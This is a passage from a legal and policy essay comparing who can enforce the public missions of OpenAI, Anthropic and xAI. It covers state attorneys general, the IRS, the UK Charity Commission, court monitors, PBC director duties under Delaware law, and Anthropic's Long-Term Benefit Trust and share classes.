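Elections make attorneys general answerable to the public and also give them reasons to seek publicity. Jennings ran for a third four-year term in 2026 against opponents who said the office needed new leadership (WHYY, *Delaware election 2026*, 2026). She easily won the Democratic nomination in September (Bouthier, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, 2026), and her party then kept every statewide office (Byrne, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*, 2026). Her office's investigation of OpenAI became public the day before the general election. Bonta sued OpenAI two weeks after the election (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance'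 in new lawsuit*, 2026), too late to help a campaign. The timing is weak evidence of motive in either case.

Both sides lobbied. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to stop OpenAI's conversion, while OpenAI recruited well-known Californians to advise on its charitable work. Nonprofits and former employees probably strengthened both officials' resistance to the first plan. Even people who welcome that result have reason for caution, because Fisher was also responding to public pressure, and elected officials who listen to campaigners will sometimes listen to the wrong ones.

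Courts are supposed to correct such mistakes, but charities often give in before a court rules. The Hershey trustees gave up before any court had finally decided whether Fisher was within his powers, and OpenAI dropped its first plan before either attorney general had to sue. Brody observes that a charity under pressure almost always prefers a quiet settlement to fighting in court. An attorney general with a weak legal argument can therefore win much the same concessions as one with a strong argument.

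Turnover among attorneys general is a slower problem. The nonprofit's warrant runs for 15 years, nearly four terms of office, and the nonprofit's mission may take longer. A later attorney general could neglect the 2025 agreements or consent to end them; the California memorandum allows termination if both sides agree in writing.

In July 2002 Fisher's office made an agreement with the Milton Hershey School and its trust that restricted conflicts of interest, and the parties replaced it within a year. The school's alumni association challenged the change in court. An appeals court allowed the association to sue in *In Re Milton Hershey School* (Pellegrini, 2005), but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it had no standing. Attorneys general from several other states had urged the court to rule that way, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge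 School* (2007). If California's attorney general and OpenAI agreed to weaken the memorandum, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could challenge them.

### Judging AI safety

A charity lawyer knows how to trace missing money but not how to tell whether a new AI model can escape its test environment. The advisers Jennings named in 2025 were lawyers and bankers. She listed safety first among her aims, but her announcement mentions no specialist in AI safety.

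Attorneys general can answer that they hire chemists and engineers when they sue over drugs, pollution and bridges. They also designed the 2025 agreements to leave technical judgements to the Safety and Security Committee, under Kolter, which decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An attorney general only has to ask whether the committee received the information it needed, considered it honestly and put the mission first, which are questions lawyers are good at answering.

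Bonta's complaint follows a similar method, alleging, for example, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", which will be harder to prove without experts.

This approach works only if the committee is independent and the attorney general can get the facts. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence. The California Attorney General has already complained that OpenAI is withholding information. A subpoena is of limited use against a company that can dispute the subpoena's scope for months while training its next model. An attorney general's office with two or three AI engineers on its permanent staff would at least know what to ask for.

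### Other possible guardians

Unlike a state attorney general, the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) covers the whole country. A charity can lose its tax exemption if its earnings go to insiders, or if it benefits private interests more than incidentally. The IRS can also tax insiders who receive more from the charity than they give in return, at 25 percent of the excess and then 200 percent if they do not repay it. These rules suit a dispute over an overpriced contract but do little about a charity that pays everyone fairly and neglects safety. Revoking the exemption would also hurt the charity more than the people who ran it badly.

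In practice, the IRS examines fewer than 1 percent of exempt organisations a year. Atkins and colleagues cite a study which found that between 26 and 46 percent of small charities the IRS had approved through a simplified form did not qualify. The IRS must also by law keep most of what it learns about a taxpayer confidential.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales is probably closer to the regulator OpenAI's critics would design. It is a permanent, specialist body, and the law protects it from ministers' instructions. It can open an inquiry, suspend or remove trustees and appoint an interim manager, and a charity can appeal to a tribunal. A charitable company also needs the Commission's consent to change its purposes, so under this system OpenAI's board could not have rewritten the company's purposes in 2020 by its vote alone. Private people with an interest in a charity may sue only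 if the Commission or a judge allows it, and this requirement keeps out some of the plaintiffs that American courts worry about.

The Charity Commission for England and Wales has to watch about 170,000 charities and has no special knowledge of AI. It may not run a charity itself, and a trading company that a charity owns is not a charity. With OpenAI, it would have met many of the same difficulties as the state attorneys general. It also has no authority in the United States, so it is useful mainly as a model for legislators.

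A court-appointed monitor could supply the expertise. The judge can choose an engineer, give that person access to the company's systems and make the company pay. Brody describes a related arrangement at HealthPartners, a nonprofit health plan in Minnesota. The attorney general wanted to put a particular person on its board, but the court made that person a special administrator instead, and HealthPartners accepted the appointment. A judge can appoint a monitor only in a court case. Neither attorney general filed one in 2025, but Bonta now has. If the judge orders OpenAI to test its models more safely, a monitor could check that it complies. The monitor would enforce only that order, not the whole mission, and would leave when the order expired.

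Giving more private parties standing to sue would reduce the dependence on two attorneys general. According to the final opinion in the Hershey alumni case, published on FindLaw, the lower court had reasoned that outside scrutiny would serve the public because the trust was so large. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, though there is a risk that its competitors would be the first to sue.

| Guardian | Resources | Local loyalty | Politics | Knowledge of AI |
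|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Few charity staff in most states, but they can hire help | Strong | Elections and lobbying | From hired experts |
| IRS | Examines very few charities | National | Its head is a presidential appointee | Little |
| Charity Commission | Permanent staff, but about 170,000 charities | National | Free of ministers' instructions | From hired experts |
| Court-appointed monitor | The company can be made to pay | None expected | Answers to a judge | The judge can choose an expert |
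| Private plaintiffs | Whatever they can afford | Varies | No elections, but private motives | Varies; rivals have the most |

A monitor looks best on most of these points but cannot act until someone with standing brings a case. For now that means an attorney general, so the practical question is how to improve the work of attorneys general rather than who should replace them.

### Representing people who cannot vote

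Jennings describes herself as the representative of "all of humanity" in the legal sense that she may appear in court for the charity's beneficiaries. They did not choose her and cannot instruct or dismiss her. A farmer in Kenya who thought Jennings had settled for too little could not sue her.

Attorneys general have always represented people outside their states, so asking one to guard a mission owed to humanity is less strange than it sounds. In 1972 New York's attorney general opposed a plan to move a retirement home for sailors from Staten Island to North Carolina, arguing that the new site was remote and had less to offer than New York City. The judge allowed the move after considering who lived in the home. Three quarters of the residents had been born abroad, and fewer than 15 percent had been living in the city before they entered.

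The usual legal answer is that an attorney general defends a charity's purpose and doesn't need to know what each beneficiary wants. This works well for a sailors' home. OpenAI's purpose leaves much more undecided, including who should benefit first and how much risk is worth taking, and people in different countries will disagree about both. An attorney general who has to decide these questions will naturally think of the people nearby. Announcing the 2025 deal, Bonta promised to protect "the safety of all Californians". This local focus may not matter much for safety, since most measures that make a model safer for Californians make it safer for everyone else too. It matters more for money, because money granted to a clinic in Fresno can't also go to one in Nairobi.

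Brody warns that when attorneys general favour their own states, no other state regulator has an interest in protecting a national or international charity's beneficiaries. She gives Health Midwest as an example of two states competing. A for-profit chain agreed to buy this nonprofit hospital system in Kansas City for $1.125 billion, and the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas each sued to remove its board. They divided about $520 million between two new foundations, one in each state. Jennings and Bonta cooperated instead, and kept OpenAI's charitable assets in one nonprofit with a worldwide purpose.

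State attorneys general could do more for people outside their states by inviting evidence from abroad before making decisions and by publishing their reasons. The California memorandum does not require either.

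## What protects the missions of AI labs that are not charities?

Attorneys general can supervise OpenAI's mission because a charity controls the company. No charity controls Anthropic or xAI, so no state official can go to court on behalf of the people those companies promised to benefit. An attorney general could still sue either company over unsafe products or misleading claims, as Bonta sued OpenAI, but only to enforce consumer law.

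Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a business, so its directors would not be diverting charitable assets even if they spent a billion dollars on something of no use to humanity. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot become one simply by voting for a merger.

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter for abusing its powers. A judge would be very unlikely to do that to a large company over a disagreement about its mission.

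### What a PBC's directors owe

Under section 365 of the code, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The section gives none of these priority. A decision meets this duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions would fail that last condition. The directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

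Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2 percent of the company's shares between them. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over its mission. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, a 2 percent stake would have been worth $30 billion. At the offer price of $83, $2 million of stock is about 24,100 shares, and many early employees probably own more than that.

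A shareholder who won would probably not collect damages from the directors. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict. The shareholder could still ask for an injunction against the decision.

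*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes how the Court of Chancery applied these rules to a change of control in July 2026. MPower Financing, a student loan company, was running out of cash and accepted money from two of its lenders in a deal that could raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must do that when they sell control, but the court dismissed the case, holding that a PBC's directors need not because they have other interests to consider.

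This ruling helps a board that wants to turn down a rich but reckless buyer, but the same lenient test would also protect a board that had stopped caring about its mission. The plaintiffs in the MPower case complained only about the price, so the court did not have to decide what counts as neglecting a public benefit.

Shareholders can also change the purpose. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a two-thirds vote for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Delaware has since repealed both requirements. Under the ordinary rule that now applies, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires a larger vote.

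Anthropic has already reworded its purpose once. According to Willison (2026), its 2021 certificate described the purpose as advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless, but a PBC's old purpose does not restrict how it uses its assets, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit may still have to use its assets for its old purpose.

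### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors, and directors who sacrifice too much profit can expect to lose their seats. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to weaken that pressure. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, describes the Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The Trust owns a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

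According to Anthropic, the Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, has joined. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees choose directors and advise the board and Anthropic's leaders, but they do not run the company or set its strategy.

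The Trust took several years to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. It began with one of five seats and gained more as time passed and Anthropic raised money. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up most of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, said the Trust "kinda" elected a majority.

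*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists the company's seven board seats as they stood on 7 October. The Trust appoints four of the directors, but one of its appointees had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three Trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. For more than four months, the Trust's appointees could not outvote the rest of the board, although the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

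### Who can enforce the Trust, and who can override it

In law the Trust is a purpose trust, like Mary Latimer's fund for two graves in Wilmington. A purpose trust holds property for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so the trust document has to say who can enforce it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who advised Anthropic, the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. If the trustees stopped doing their job, the company they are supposed to check would be one of the few parties able to sue them.

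A state attorney general might argue that the Trust is charitable because its purpose refers to humanity. I doubt this would succeed. A charitable trust must have only charitable purposes, and these trustees must also consider stockholders' interests. Even if an attorney general won, the only asset to protect would be a share with no right to any money.

The Trust probably could not bring a balancing suit either, because one Class T share is far less than 2 percent of the company and has no market value. OpenAI's nonprofit, with its large stake, would easily meet the threshold. But Anthropic's trustees have little need for a lawsuit, since they can replace most of the board. The certificate also gives them advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

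Investors may be able to take these powers away. When Anthropic filed confidentially for its offering in June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a legal paper that rated Anthropic's model above OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Outsiders could not check the details, because the Trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report.

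Four days later Anthropic had to publish the Trust and founder agreements. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were among 33 exhibits to the filing. Securities law exists to protect investors, but it produced more disclosure here than charity law has at OpenAI, whose contract on the Safety and Security Committee's powers was still unpublished in September.

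The offering also gave Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. They hold these votes through a jointly owned company, which has one share of Class F stock, and can use them to elect the directors the Trust does not choose. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

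Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters but has no financial value. They lose it if they leave for a competitor. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Giving them this power is probably safer for the mission than leaving it with investors, because Class F and Class E stock pay nothing. But the founders and many employees also own ordinary shares, so they have a financial stake in the company, which the trustees are not meant to have.

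Neither the founders nor the Trust can easily drop the public benefit without the other. The board, whose majority the Trust chooses, normally has to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote. But the two could agree to drop it, or the founders and employees could first use their power to overrule the Trust.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes what happens once most of the founders have left and their Class F stock is gone. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. If the Class T stock goes too, directors must still follow the provisions on public benefit, but Anthropic would be close to an ordinary PBC, relying on the lenient balancing test.

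Some of Anthropic's current arrangements are also looser than those of OpenAI's PBC, whose nominations committee must be fully independent. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power over its board, and it has used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations committee.

### How xAI dropped its commitment

Musk's xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. A Nevada benefit corporation is supposed to have a material positive effect on society and the environment. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had given up the status by 9 May 2024. xAI had not publicly announced the change, and Fortune was still describing it as a PBC a year later.

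Shareholders can approve giving up benefit status without asking a court or an attorney general, and Musk was xAI's largest shareholder. Three months after xAI gave up its status, he sued OpenAI in federal court for abandoning its charitable mission. The two companies had made different promises, and giving up benefit status breaks no law. But OpenAI had to negotiate with two states for more than a year to restructure, while xAI dropped its public commitment with so little notice that the press missed it. xAI is now part of SpaceX, an ordinary business corporation.

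### If a board abandoned its mission tomorrow

Suppose the directors of each company decided openly to pursue profit alone:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards the mission | A charity with Class N stock | A purpose trust with one Class T share | Nobody |
| Who must be told | Both attorneys general, 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a new mission for the PBC | Shareholders, before voting on a new purpose; trustees, before some major actions | Nobody |
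| Who may sue | Either attorney general, the nonprofit, its directors, or shareholders with 2 percent of the PBC | Shareholders with $2 million of stock; the company and some long-term shareholders can enforce the Trust | Nobody over a public mission |
| What a court could order | An injunction, removal of directors or return of charitable assets | An injunction; damages are unlikely | Nothing to restore a public mission |

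A board is more likely to neglect its mission than to renounce it. At OpenAI, the attorneys general might notice neglect at one of their regular meetings with the company. Anthropic must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on its objectives for the public benefit, how it measures progress and how well it has done. It need not publish the statement, but a listed company with thousands of shareholders would struggle to keep it private.

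A shareholder who thought the statement revealed neglect would still have to overcome section 365. Suppose Anthropic released a model that its own safety staff thought too dangerous, and the directors explained that the company would lose its influence over AI if it fell behind. A judge would ask whether the directors had informed themselves and whether any sensible person could agree with them. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. If he is right, the directors could cite a business reason for the release that the company had already published. The trustees, if willing, could remove the directors without proving anything.

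### The price of a tighter bond

Charity law protects a mission better, but a charity has no shares to sell, which limits how much money its founders can raise. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November offering and the private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That is almost 900 times what donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit, and more than any donor could have supplied.

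A company controlled by a charity can still raise money by selling shares, and investors have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. But this control gives investors another risk to consider, because a state official can challenge the company's plans. In June, Fortune quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement to get a reasonable valuation in its own offering.

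Investors do not seem to mind a mission much in itself. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount Anthropic's stock because of its PBC status. Investors bought the stock anyway, even though they had no realistic chance of choosing the board. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price. Investors may have been relaxed about the mission partly because outsiders cannot easily enforce it.

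Founders can see this too. Anthropic and xAI were both founded after OpenAI, and neither was set up as a nonprofit. This is weak evidence that charity law put their founders off, since they may have wanted to sell shares and pay staff in stock. But a founder cannot take back a laboratory given to a charity, whereas one who chooses a benefit corporation can later give up that status, as Musk did with xAI. If states police charities more strictly, some future founders will choose benefit corporations instead, leaving the public with less protection than it now has with OpenAI.

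A public benefit corporation (PBC) can strengthen its commitment to its mission. Delaware lets its certificate of incorporation treat directors' failure to balance profit with other interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which would expose them to damages. The certificate can also require annual public reports, and it could copy OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Shareholders could later vote to remove any of these terms, so a company that meant to be bound would also need to give a veto over such changes to someone with no financial stake.
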